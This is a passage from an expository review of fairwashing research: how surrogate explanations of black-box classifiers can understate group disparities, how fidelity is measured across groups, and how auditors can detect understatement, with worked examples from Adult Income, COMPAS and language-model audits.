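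The supplement also covers trees and rule lists. The table gives the fidelity of surrogates with at most half the black box's parity gap, averaged over the four black boxes. The brackets show the change in fidelity, in percentage points, from a surrogate trained without that limit on the gap.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Rule list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 93.0% (−1.8) | 90.1% (−1.2) | 86.8% (−0.2) |
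| Marketing | 96.7% (−0.4) | 96.9% (−0.7) | 94.5% (−0.9) |
| COMPAS | 82.4% (−11.0) | 88.4% (−6.6) | 83.8% (−6.3) |
| Default Credit | 91.9% (+2.5) | 96.1% (−1.8) | 96.3% (−1.2) |

Halving the gap reduced fidelity by less than 2 points on average outside COMPAS, but by between 6 and 11 points on COMPAS. Aïvodji and colleagues' conclusion that the fairness limit causes no important loss of fidelity is therefore too strong for COMPAS. The best type of surrogate also changed there. Without a limit, logistic regressions were nearly as faithful as trees, but they were 6 points worse when the gap was halved.

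The rule lists for Adult Income lost almost no fidelity, probably because even the most faithful ones already had a much smaller gap than the black boxes. The unrestricted list in the previous table, trained on true incomes from the same census data, had a gap of 0.091. If the surrogates were similar, a company could have trained one in good faith, with no fairness limit, and still understated its model's gap by nearly half.

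### Why only the parity gap tests the trade-off

On COMPAS, limits on predictive equality, equal opportunity and equalized odds did not reduce the fidelity of any type of surrogate to any black box. This would be surprising if the surrogates had really halved the black boxes' unfairness on these measures, which was as high as 0.31.

The likely explanation is that the study calculated the surrogates' error rates against the black box's predictions rather than the true outcomes. In an experiment that compared each surrogate with several black boxes, the same logistic regression had an equalized odds gap of 0.02 with one black box and 0.04 with the others. A gap based on true outcomes would have stayed the same, because those outcomes do not depend on the black box.

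If the black box's answers count as the truth, a perfect copy has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it has no gap on any of the three measures, however unfair the black box is. Fidelity and fairness then no longer conflict, and the curves for these measures show little about how much of the black box's unfairness a surrogate can leave out. The parity gap avoids this problem because it uses no outcomes, so the comparisons below with the theoretical limit and the constant-answer baseline use only the parity gap.

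### The shape of the curve

The same experiment gives fidelities at fixed limits, which show how the curve continues past the halfway point. The table covers logistic regressions on two datasets. Except in the first row, each range includes any reported fidelities to black boxes other than the one the surrogate copied. The theoretical limits use the black boxes' average gaps, 0.165 and 0.26, and assume that women make up a third of Adult Income and white defendants 40% of COMPAS.

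| Limit on the parity gap | Adult Income, measured | Adult Income, theoretical limit | COMPAS, measured | COMPAS, theoretical limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% to 95% | 100% | 93% to 94% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 92% to 94% | 98% | 76% to 81% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 90% to 92% | 96% | 72% to 75% | 92% |
| 0.03 | 89% to 92% | 95% | 69% to 72% | 91% |

On Adult Income, the measured curve runs roughly parallel to the theoretical limit and about 5 points below it. Most of that distance exists even without a fairness constraint, because a logistic regression cannot copy these black boxes perfectly. A perfect copy would lose at least 2.7 points of fidelity (a third of 0.08) if the gap were halved. The logistic regressions lost only 1.8, which is possible because they could replace some of their existing errors with errors that reduce the gap.

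The same arithmetic is less reassuring for an auditor, because the limit it gives is loose. With a fidelity of 93% and a smaller group that makes up a third of the cases, the black box's gap could be up to 0.21 larger than the surrogate's. The real difference was about 0.08, but the limit also allows for no difference or one more than twice as large.

On COMPAS, the logistic regressions reached 72% to 75% fidelity at a parity gap of 0.05, far below the theoretical limit. Fairness alone required a loss of only 8 or 9 points from a perfect copy. The rest of the loss came from the surrogates and the way the method trained them. At the same parity gap, trees reached 77% to 83% and rule lists 77% to 80%.

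### The constant-answer baseline

The constant-answer baseline is higher on Marketing than on Adult Income because few bank customers open a term deposit, so a fidelity of 97% on Marketing is not necessarily better than 93% on Adult Income. The study does not give the share of positive answers from each black box, so the baselines below are estimates.

FairCORELS could always have returned a rule list with one answer for everyone, so the baseline cannot be higher than the lowest fidelity on the rule-list curve, which is about 80% for Adult Income, 92% for Marketing, 60% for COMPAS and 90% for Default Credit. The data give a rough lower bound, because models trained for accuracy usually predict the rarer outcome no more often than it occurs. That outcome occurs for about 24% of people in Adult Income, 11% in Marketing, 46% in COMPAS and 22% in Default Credit, which puts the baselines at about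 76%, 89%, 54% and 78% or higher.

The last column shows how many of the constant surrogate's disagreements the logistic regressions with half the parity gap removed.

| Dataset | Estimated baseline | Fidelity at half the gap | Disagreements removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 76% to 80% | 93.0% | 65% to 71% |
| Marketing | 89% to 92% | 96.7% | 59% to 70% |
| COMPAS | 54% to 60% | 82.4% | 56% to 62% |
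| Default Credit | 78% to 90% | 91.9% | 19% to 63% |

By this standard, the Marketing surrogates were no better than those for Adult Income, and the COMPAS surrogates were only slightly worse, even though their raw fidelity was 14 points lower than that of the Marketing surrogates. The rule lists for Adult Income look much weaker, because at 86.8% fidelity they remove less than half of the constant surrogate's disagreements.

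The Default Credit results need the most caution. Adding the fairness limit raised the fidelity of the logistic regressions by 2.5 percentage points, but a limit only rules out models, so it cannot raise the best possible fidelity. Training without the limit must therefore have missed better logistic regressions. The ones it found had an average fidelity of about 89%, which may be no better than always giving the same answer, while trees and rule lists copied the same black boxes with fidelities of 96% to 99%.

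Default Credit also had hardly any unfairness to remove. A perfect copy of the black box could halve a parity gap of 0.03 by changing at most 0.75% of its decisions. The suing group had about 5,000 people, and the margin of error for the gap in a sample of that size is around 0.02, so halving the gap may change it by less than it would vary between two random samples. The high fidelities on this dataset are therefore poor evidence that a surrogate can hide a serious disparity. Adult Income is much better evidence, because its black boxes had substantial gaps and its surrogates clearly beat the baseline.

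### New people and updated models

Aïvodji and colleagues measured the fidelities above on the suing group, whose data they had also used to train the surrogates, so overfitting could have inflated the results. They found similar curves on the test data, where a surrogate that was fairer than its black box in the suing group usually had about the same fairness advantage and fidelity.

Testing the surrogate on a second sample is therefore a weak check for an auditor. A few surrogates lost considerable fidelity on the new people, but Aïvodji and colleagues expect most to pass.

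They also tested whether a surrogate made for one black box would fit another, as might happen when a company updates its model and keeps the old explanation. On Adult Income, a logistic regression with a limit of 0.05 on predictive equality had 95% fidelity to the neural network it copied, and 94%, 95% and 93% to the other three black boxes.

This result arose largely because the black boxes agreed with each other on 95% to 96% of people. If two black boxes agree on 95% of cases, a surrogate's fidelity to one can differ from its fidelity to the other by at most 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that stable fidelity after an update is no evidence that the surrogate reproduces the model's treatment of groups, but it does not show whether an explanation would stay faithful after a major change to the model.

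These measurements are now five years old, and there seems to be no published replication from 2025 or 2026. Hinns and colleagues review work on fairwashing in their January 2026 paper but report no new measurements of surrogates. The exact fidelities would probably change with newer black boxes, larger datasets or better search methods. The finding on Adult Income is less likely to disappear, since a better search can only raise the curve.

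### The Rashomon set

An auditor usually has a surrogate with a known fidelity and wants to know how much the gap could differ for another surrogate that is about as faithful. The answer depends on the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type that perform nearly as well as the best one.

For surrogates, performance means fidelity. If $L(s)$ is the disagreement with the black box and $s^*$ is the best surrogate, the set is

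$$\{\, s \in \mathcal{S} : L(s) \le (1+\tau)\, L(s^*) \,\},$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. Suppose the lender's best tree disagrees with the black box on 4.5% of applicants, and $\tau = 0.25$. The set then contains every tree with a disagreement of up to 5.6%. Both versions of the tree from the previous section qualify, so the set includes one tree with a parity gap of 0.275 and another with a gap of 0.108.

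Nobody can list all the models in a large Rashomon set, but finding the range of unfairness only requires its two extremes. Coston and colleagues find them by swapping the roles of the two quantities in the original problem:

$$\min_{s} \; \text{gap}(s) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{s} \; \text{gap}(s), \qquad \text{each subject to} \quad L(s) \le \text{limit}.$$

The gap here is signed, so its range can extend from an advantage for one group to an advantage for the other. An adapted version of the reductions method finds both ends of this range by penalizing poor performance instead of unfairness. The minimum gives the same information as reading the unfairness at a given fidelity from the fidelity-unfairness curve. The maximum adds new information by showing how far an equally faithful surrogate could overstate the gap.

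Coston and colleagues developed the method for models that predict real outcomes. They argue that a bank can specify an acceptable default rate more easily than an acceptable gap in credit scores. The method also suits a legal question in the United States, where a company may have to defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group as a business necessity. That defense is harder if a fairer model performs equally well.

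One study compared the COMPAS risk score with logistic regressions that used only age and the number of prior offenses. Among the regressions with a loss within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference between the average predictions for Black and white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120, compared with 0.194 for COMPAS itself. Choosing among equally good models could therefore change this gap substantially, but it could not remove every disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, all of these models gave higher average predictions to Black defendants, by between 0.044 and 0.117.

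Aïvodji and colleagues applied the method to logistic regression surrogates with fidelities from 70% to 98%. A surrogate's gap is good evidence about the black box's gap if every surrogate in the set has a similar one, but high fidelity does little to prevent understatement if some surrogates have much smaller gaps. The range of gaps was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the smaller loss of fidelity on Adult Income in their other experiments.

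The difference between the results on Adult Income and COMPAS is not explained in detail, but the theoretical limit accounts for part of it. At 95% fidelity, a surrogate for Adult Income can reduce the black box's parity gap by up to 0.15, which is nearly all of it. On COMPAS, the largest possible reduction is 0.125, less than half of the black box's gap.

The number of features probably matters too. The surrogates for Adult Income had 40 yes-or-no features, while those for COMPAS had 11. With more features, more surrogates can reach the same fidelity while making different errors. The COMPAS black boxes had only a few facts about each defendant, mainly age and criminal history, so a surrogate that reduces the gap by using criminal history differently soon disagrees with them on many defendants.

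The two extremes do not show an auditor what a typical surrogate looks like, and the smallest gap may belong to a very unusual model that nobody would find without looking for it. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) present ways to sample models from a Rashomon set and conclude that people who want a fair model should search for one deliberately. Their work concerns models of equal accuracy, but similar sampling could show how a company's surrogate compares with typical surrogates of the same fidelity. This would require the black box's outputs for a sample of people, and an auditor who has those can usually measure the black box's gap directly.

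## Fidelity compared between groups

An auditor cannot see from overall fidelity whose decisions a surrogate gets wrong. For that she needs group fidelity, which is fidelity computed within one group $g$:

$$F_g = P(s = b \mid G = g).$$

Overall fidelity is the average of the group fidelities, weighted by group size. The surrogate that closes the lender's parity gap by approving 80 extra people in group B has 92% fidelity overall, but 100% in group A and 80% in group B.

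Balagopalan and colleagues summarize such differences with two measures. Writing $F$ for overall fidelity, they are:

- the *gap from the average*, $\max_g (F - F_g)$, which is how far the worst-served group falls below overall fidelity
- the *gap between groups*, which is the average of $\lvert F_g - F_h \rvert$ over all pairs of groups.

For the surrogate with 80 extra approvals, the gap from the average is 12 percentage points and the gap between groups is 20. With only two groups, the gap from the average equals the gap between them multiplied by the better-served group's share of cases, here 0.6 × 20. It is therefore small relative to the gap between groups when the worse-served group contains most people. With more groups, the gap from the average can exceed the gap between groups, because one small group may have much lower fidelity than all the others.

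High fidelity is also generally easier to achieve in a group where the black box nearly always gives the same answer. For example, a surrogate that refuses every applicant matches the lender's black box on 50% of group A and 70% of group B, since those are the shares that the black box refuses. The surrogate's fidelity gap between groups is 20 points, the same size as the black box's parity gap, even though the surrogate treats everyone identically.

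### An audit of four explanation methods

Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression as black boxes on half of each dataset, fitted the explanations on another 30%, and tested both on a final 10%. None of the models received group membership as an input.

They tested two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and an additive model. SHAP divides a prediction among the features so that their contributions add up to the black box's output. The additive model sums a separate curve for each feature.

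The table gives the results for the neural networks in percentage points. Each cell lists the gap from the average, then the gap between groups.

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income: income above $50,000 | Women and men | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Law school: passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
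| Intensive care: death | Women and men | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Recidivism: reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

The largest gap between a group's fidelity and the average was 21.4 points for a local method and 13.5 for a global one, both on the law school data. A company could truthfully report high average fidelity while one racial group received much less faithful explanations. When the black box was a logistic regression, no gap exceeded 3.7 points.

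On Adult Income, explanations were probably less faithful for men than for women. LIME's fidelity gap from the average is about a third of its gap between groups, and women make up about a third of the dataset, which implies that women had the higher fidelity. Their fidelity cannot exceed 100%, so LIME agreed with the network on at most 79.4% of men. The likely reason is that the network predicts a low income for most women, which is easy for a surrogate to copy. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everyone would have a fidelity gap of 16 to 17 points, equal to the black boxes' parity gap. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

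The smaller gaps may be noise. Balagopalan and colleagues report that many gaps were significantly greater than zero, but neither measure can be negative, so even chance differences produce positive gaps. Their test seems to compare five repetitions of the experiment with zero, in which case any gap that appeared in all five would count as significant. The recidivism test set had only about 615 people. If a surrogate had 90% fidelity in both groups and the groups made up 60% and 40% of the data, chance would produce an average gap of about 2 points, close to the 2.4 and 2.3 in the table. The Adult Income gap of 20.6 points is far too large to be explained by chance. The law school gaps are also large, but the test set had only about 2,000 students in five groups, so the figure for the smallest group is imprecise.

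SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because its contributions always add up to the black box's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features to make the explanations shorter. The gaps for LIME and some decision trees also grew with fewer features. Shortening an explanation to make it readable may therefore reduce its fidelity more for one group than for another.

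The fidelity gap between groups also depends on how fidelity is measured. For trees trained to copy the logistic regression on the intensive care data, the gap between women and men was 1.2 points in label agreement but 8.1 points in AUROC. The logistic regression itself had a parity gap of only 1 point, so a model that treats groups almost equally in terms of parity can still have a surrogate that ranks cases much better in one group than in another.

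### Rebalancing and fairer black boxes

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by giving the worse-served group more weight in training. For the trees, they repeated randomly chosen cases from minority groups until all groups were the same size. This did not reduce the gaps consistently. It looked promising for the neural network on the intensive care data but substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on the same data.

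For LIME, they trained each local model twice, giving more weight the second time to cases the first version got wrong. With neural networks as black boxes, this reduced the gaps on three datasets but not on recidivism. Some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Neither remedy changed overall fidelity much, so a designer loses little by trying them.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tried changing the black box by retraining two neural networks to have smaller parity gaps. The gap fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on the law school data and from 0.02 to 0.006 on the intensive care data.

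| Surrogate of the neural network | Gap between groups, label agreement: before and after | Gap between groups, AUROC: before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law school, additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| Law school, tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| Intensive care, additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| Intensive care, tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |

The gaps in label agreement all fell, but for trees the gaps in AUROC rose. The improvement on the law school data may also have a trivial cause. When Balagopalan and colleagues reduced that network's parity gap to about 1 point, it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. Any surrogate can copy such a model well in every group by predicting a pass for everyone.

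Withholding group membership did not prevent fidelity gaps because other features reveal it. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore kept only ten features in the intensive care data, all almost unrelated to sex. The gaps in label agreement for additive models and trees fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the black boxes then predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a constant surrogate would again have done well. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), a follow-up on LIME, found that the gaps depend on both the data and the type of black box. It also reports that leaving out the sensitive attribute can make explanations less accurate, especially for neural networks.

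### Effects on decisions

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer to estimate the harm from unequal fidelity. The officer sees a neural network's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation that may be unfaithful, then decides whom to admit. Average fidelity was 85%, and the gap from the average varied from 0 to 15 points. They compared men and women because the two groups passed the exam equally often in the data.

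Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly. The simulation implied that unequal explanations would cause wrong decisions for more than 200 (about 0.3%) of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

The simulation is weak evidence about real admissions. Its probabilities that the officer decides correctly came from experiments on a different task, and it is based on the assumption that people make better decisions when explanations are faithful. Under that assumption, a fidelity gap will naturally produce a gap in decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge the strong assumptions and call for studies with real users.

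### Explanations that list important features

Many explanations list the features that mattered most for a decision, and readers may care more about whether that list is right than about label agreement. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared how accurate these lists were for different groups, using six local methods on credit, student performance and COMPAS data.

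One of their fidelity measures is the share of the explanation's top five features that are also among the model's top five. It applies only to logistic regressions, whose weights show which features matter most. The other measure also works for neural networks. It adds a little random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and records how much the predicted probability changes. A large change means the explanation missed something important.

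They also compared how stable, consistent and short the explanations were. The explanations differed significantly between groups in 30 (18.5%) of the 162 combinations of dataset, black box, method and measure. If the groups did not differ, chance would produce about eight significant results, so it is unlikely to explain all 30. On the noise-based measure, the explanations differed significantly in 11 of 36 combinations, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks.

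SHAP had the most significant differences in these two fidelity measures, although Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap for it when it used all features. These results are compatible because SHAP's contributions can add up to exactly the right output for everyone even when its list of top features is less reliable for one group.

Later research has found similar differences for language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explanation methods on four models from the BERT family and GPT-2. Much of their data consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". In one test, they removed the words an explanation rated as important and measured how much the model's confidence fell. Every method showed significant gender differences in at least some settings, even when the researchers trained the models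 only on balanced data, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied language models that turn SHAP values into written explanations. Withholding protected attributes such as race could remove some differences in content and tone, but not the differences in faithfulness that came from the models' expectations about other features. The only setups with no significant difference between social groups were the two most expensive models with protected attributes withheld. The paper points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not address such differences.

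### The direction of the errors

Equal group fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate shows the right parity gap. The black box that Dai and colleagues described in 2021 approves one group above a value of 5 and the other above 6. Suppose 10% of each group has a value between 5 and 5.5, and another 10% has a value between 5.5 and 6. A surrogate with a single cut-off of 5.5 then wrongly refuses 10% of the first group and wrongly approves 10% of the second. Its fidelity is 90% in both groups, so both fidelity gaps are zero, but it changes the parity gap by 0.20.

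Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this problem with a third version of the gap between groups, based on mean signed errors, which equals the change in the parity gap. On Adult Income, this version was only 0.8 points for LIME and the neural network, although the gap in label agreement was 20.6 points. If they computed the errors from yes-or-no answers, as their definitions suggest, LIME reproduced the network's parity gap almost exactly despite matching its labels far less often for men than for women. If they used probabilities, the result describes average scores and is only weak evidence about decisions. The largest signed-error gap for any method was 4.9 points, for trees on the law school data.

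Dai and colleagues proposed training explanations to preserve the parity gap. They added a term to LIME's objective that penalizes the difference between the surrogate's parity gap and the black box's, and tested it on a neural network trained on COMPAS data. They called the results promising but meant the method mainly to start a discussion. A company could use such a penalty to make its explanations reflect its model's parity gap more accurately.

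### How error rates shrink the gap

Even a surrogate that makes the same kinds of errors in both groups will usually understate the parity gap. In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, derived this from the surrogate's error rates, treating the black box's answers as the truth. For each group $g$, let

- $p_g$ be the black box's approval rate
- $t_g$ be the surrogate's true positive rate, the share of the black box's approvals that it also approves
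- $f_g$ be its false positive rate, the share of the black box's refusals that it approves.

The approval-rate formula from the first section applies here too, with the black box's approvals in place of the people who would repay. If both groups have the same rates $t$ and $f$, it gives

$$\text{gap}(s) = (t - f) \times \text{gap}(b).$$

Unless the surrogate is perfect, $t-f$ is less than 1 and the gap shrinks. The errors move both approval rates toward the same middle value, because the surrogate can wrongly refuse more applicants in a group with many approvals and wrongly approve more in a group with many refusals.

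Suppose a surrogate of the lender's black box has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$ in both groups. In group A, it approves 270 of the 300 people whom the black box approves and 15 of the 300 whom it refuses, for an approval rate of 0.475. In group B, it approves 108 of the 120 whom the black box approves and 14 of the 280 whom it refuses, for a rate of 0.305. The surrogate's parity gap is therefore 0.17, which is 0.85 times the black box's gap of 0.20. Its decisions differ from the black box's for 71 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 92.9%.

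The gap can shrink much more when approvals are rare. The stricter lender described earlier approves only 5% of applicants. One of its surrogates has 95% fidelity but approves only half of the people the lender approves, so $t$ is 0.50 and $f$ is 0.026. If these rates were the same in both groups, the surrogate would show less than half of the black box's parity gap, even if no one had tried to hide it.

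When the rates differ between groups, the formula gains two terms:

$$\text{gap}(s) = (t_B - f_B)\,\text{gap}(b) + (t_A - t_B)\,p_A + (f_A - f_B)(1-p_A).$$

The surrogate with 80 extra approvals in group B makes no other errors, so $t_A$ and $t_B$ are 1, $f_A$ is 0 and $f_B$ is 80/280, or about 0.286. The formula gives a parity gap of 0.714 × 0.20 − 0.286 × 0.50, which is zero. The surrogate with equal error rates shows most of the original gap, although the two have almost the same overall fidelity, at 92% and 92.9% respectively. Their group fidelities are very different. The first surrogate has 100% fidelity in group A and 80% in group B, while the second has 92.5% and 93.5%.

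### Whether understatement is unavoidable

Shamsabadi and colleagues use "fairwashing" to mean any understatement of a black box's parity gap, deliberate or not. They conclude too broadly that if a black box has such a gap, fairwashing is impossible to eliminate completely.

A perfect copy has the same gap as the black box. Shamsabadi and colleagues treat this case as a trivial exception, but the exact trees described earlier show that a perfect copy is sometimes possible for small ensembles.

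Imperfect surrogates can also overstate the gap. The earlier surrogate that wrongly refuses 70 people in group B has a parity gap of 0.375. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the surrogate's gap is never larger than the black box's, on the grounds that a company would have no reason to use a surrogate that makes its model look worse. That may be true of a company trying to avoid blame, but a company that trains a surrogate in good faith might not check whether the surrogate's errors widen or narrow the gap.

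Shamsabadi and colleagues call part of the understatement irreducible, but its size also depends on an arbitrary choice of which group's error rates to use. They define this part as $(1 + f - t) \times \text{gap}(b)$, with the error rates taken from one group. For the surrogate with 80 extra approvals, it is 0.057 with group B's rates and zero with group A's.

An imperfect surrogate with equal error rates in both groups always understates a parity gap. In experiments by Shamsabadi and colleagues, an honest surrogate's gap was usually smaller than the black box's when the two differed. An auditor should therefore expect some understatement even from an honest company.

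### The FRAUD-Detect test

Shamsabadi and colleagues used the error rates to design a test called FRAUD-Detect, which aims to distinguish deliberate fairwashing from ordinary errors. The auditor needs the black box's decisions for the suing group, the surrogate's answers for the same people, and each person's group. She computes $t$ and $f$ in both groups and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

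$$D = t_A\ln\frac{t_A}{t_B} + (1-t_A)\ln\frac{1-t_A}{1-t_B} + f_A\ln\frac{f_A}{f_B} + (1-f_A)\ln\frac{1-f_A}{1-f_B}.$$

$D$ is zero if the error rates are equal across groups and grows as the differences between them increase. Under the test, a $D$ above a chosen threshold counts as fairwashing.

The table applies it to five surrogates of the lender's black box, whose parity gap is 0.20.

| Surrogate's errors | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B | Overall fidelity | Surrogate's parity gap | $D$ |
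| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same error rates in both groups | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 80 wrongful approvals in B | 100% | 80% | 92.0% | 0 | 0.34 |
| 60 wrongful refusals in A, 40 wrongful approvals in B | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 0 | Infinite |
| 35 wrongful approvals and 35 wrongful refusals in B | 100% | 82.5% | 93.0% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 70 wrongful refusals in B | 100% | 82.5% | 93.0% | 0.375 | 0.88 |

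The test is clearly better than group fidelity for the surrogate that refuses 60 people in group A and approves 40 more in group B. This surrogate's fidelity is equal in the two groups, so comparing group fidelities would not reveal the problem, but its error rates are very different.

However, the last two surrogates have a higher $D$ than the one with 80 wrongful approvals, even though neither understates the parity gap. $D$ measures how much the error rates differ, not which group benefits. It also depends on the order of the groups. Swapping A and B makes $D$ infinite for every surrogate in the table except the one with equal error rates, because the formula then divides by zero. To avoid this, an auditor would need to adjust rates of exactly 0 or 1.

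An auditor with the data for this test can also compute the black box's parity gap in the suing group and compare it with the surrogate's. Shamsabadi and colleagues consider that comparison insufficient, since honest design choices can also produce a difference. But $D$ cannot establish intent either, because an honest surrogate can also have unequal error rates. The suing group is unlikely to be a random sample, and the main advantage of $D$ may be that it is less sensitive to this. If refused applicants sue more often than approved ones, the parity gap in the suing group could be far from the gap among all applicants. The rates $t$ and $f$ are less affected because they are calculated separately for approved and refused people.

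On COMPAS, Shamsabadi and colleagues trained trees and logistic regressions to copy four black boxes under increasingly strict limits on the parity gap. $D$ rose as the surrogates' gaps fell. For trees that copied a random forest, halving the gap roughly quadrupled $D$. They found that keeping $D$ low greatly restricted how much of the parity gap a surrogate could hide.

The threshold is hard to choose because Shamsabadi and colleagues recommend setting it just above the level that honest errors would produce, which varies between datasets, and an auditor has no honest surrogate to compare with. They report values of $D$ for mild and strong understatement, which they label 5% and 50% fairwashing. For trees that copied AdaBoost, the averages were 0.105 and 0.206 on COMPAS, and 0.035 and 0.034 on the bank marketing data. A threshold of 0.10 would flag the average case of mild understatement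 on COMPAS but miss the average case of strong understatement on the marketing data.

The values also varied considerably between repetitions on the same dataset. The 0.206 for strong understatement on COMPAS had a spread of ±0.078, so individual results often came close to those for mild understatement. Hinns and colleagues describe large differences in group fidelity as possible evidence of fairwashing, but note that some difference is inevitable with an imperfect surrogate. A high $D$ therefore gives an auditor reason to ask for the black box's decisions on a random sample of applicants, but does not prove deception.

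### An audit of language models

A surrogate may also need more data to reproduce a group disparity than to reproduce the black box's scores. In *Audit Me If You Can* (January 2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues studied how to audit language models with as few queries as possible. In one experiment, the black box was a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased by changing training labels, mostly for comments about marginalized groups. They measured the disparity as the difference in AUROC between comments about white people and comments about Black people, which was about 0.14. AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so unlike the parity gap, it requires true labels.

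They trained a surrogate on the classifier's scores and tracked how it improved. Its scores and rankings closely matched the black box's after a few hundred queries, but it reproduced the disparity reliably only after about 500 to 750. Before that, it often got the direction of the disparity right but the size far wrong. The surrogate was BERT, a small language model that is not readable, so this experiment is about copying a model rather than explaining it. It still shows how an auditor who stopped once the scores matched could get the disparity wrong.

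Hartmann and colleagues therefore consider all surrogates whose scores are within 0.01 of the black box's on every comment queried so far, rather than relying on one. They search these surrogates for the two with the largest and smallest disparity, which resembles finding the range of unfairness in a Rashomon set. The auditor then queries the comments on which those two disagree most, which rules out more of the remaining surrogates and narrows the range of disparities.

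For the hate-speech classifier, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error in the estimated disparity below 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. In a second experiment, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748.

The range was much less reliable in the second experiment. It contained the true disparity 95.4% of the time for the hate-speech classifier but only 33.3% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger model that BERT imitated less well. The true value was usually close to the range, about 0.01 outside it on average. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the surrogate and the black box are very different kinds of model.

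## Is fidelity a good measure of explanation quality?

Researchers use fidelity largely because it is quick and easy to compute. The calculation takes seconds and requires only the two models' outputs on the same cases, so researchers don't have to recruit people to judge the explanations or know how the black box works. They can also use it to compare different kinds of surrogate, such as a tree and a logistic regression, on one scale. Studies with human readers are slower, and many researchers skip them. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision. Only 36 of the papers included a user study.

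Explanations can be judged on more than fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a framework for medical devices written at the US Food and Drug Administration, adds consistency (similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility (the explanation matches what an expert would point to) and usefulness (the explanation helps people do their task better). Plausibility can conflict with fidelity, because if a model relies on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert.

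Someone who takes high fidelity as proof of a good explanation has to accept four claims:

1. An explanation should be true of the model it explains.
2. A surrogate whose outputs match the model's is true of the model.
3. Agreement on a sample of cases carries over to other cases.
4. An average over everyone is enough.

### Truth to the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that explanations should be faithful to the model but argues that post-hoc ones never are. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. A completely faithful surrogate would equal the black box, so nobody would need the black box. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. People who don't know which ones are wrong cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either.

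Rudin is right that a perfect and readable copy could replace the original. But a perfect copy may still be unreadable, like the 890-leaf tree for the breast cancer data. Her point about 90% agreement is too strong for individual decisions. A refused applicant knows that the black box refused her, so if the surrogate approves her, she can see that it is wrong about her case. Someone who has the surrogate but not the black box's decisions, as an auditor may, cannot see these errors.

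The philosopher Páez argues that a surrogate need not be literally true. He compares short trees and rule lists to toy models in science. The ideal gas model assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide, which is false of every real gas, but it helps people understand why gases behave as they do. In his view, a surrogate is a tool, and people understand a black box if they can use it successfully and work out what it would do with different inputs. He requires that the surrogate approximate the black box reasonably well and that user studies show its intended readers understand it.

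One of Páez's examples is a tree extracted from a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes. He says patients can see from the tree that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking affects whether the model classifies them as high-risk. In a user study, people answered more questions about risky subpopulations correctly with this tree than with a rule list.

Páez also points out that a physicist can ask which causes make a difference to a gas's behavior and expect one answer, whereas many surrogates can copy the same black box equally well with different features and weights. He concludes that a surrogate's value must come from what people can do with it, not from resembling the black box's structure.

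Páez's account also has a problem when many surrogates are equally faithful. If two of them give a patient conflicting answers about what the forest would predict after she stops smoking, at least one is wrong, and she can't tell which from their fidelity. Páez still requires a kind of truth, but only of the conclusions people draw about the black box, not of the surrogate's inner workings.

This makes the right standard depend on the user. The surrogate that approves 70 extra people in group B predicts every decision in group A correctly, so an applicant from group A could rely on it to predict her decision. An auditor who uses it to estimate the parity gap gets 0.025 instead of 0.20, so by Páez's own test the surrogate is inadequate for the auditor. Páez lists auditors among the people who could benefit from surrogates, but discusses the benefits in detail only for developers and the people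 affected by the decisions.

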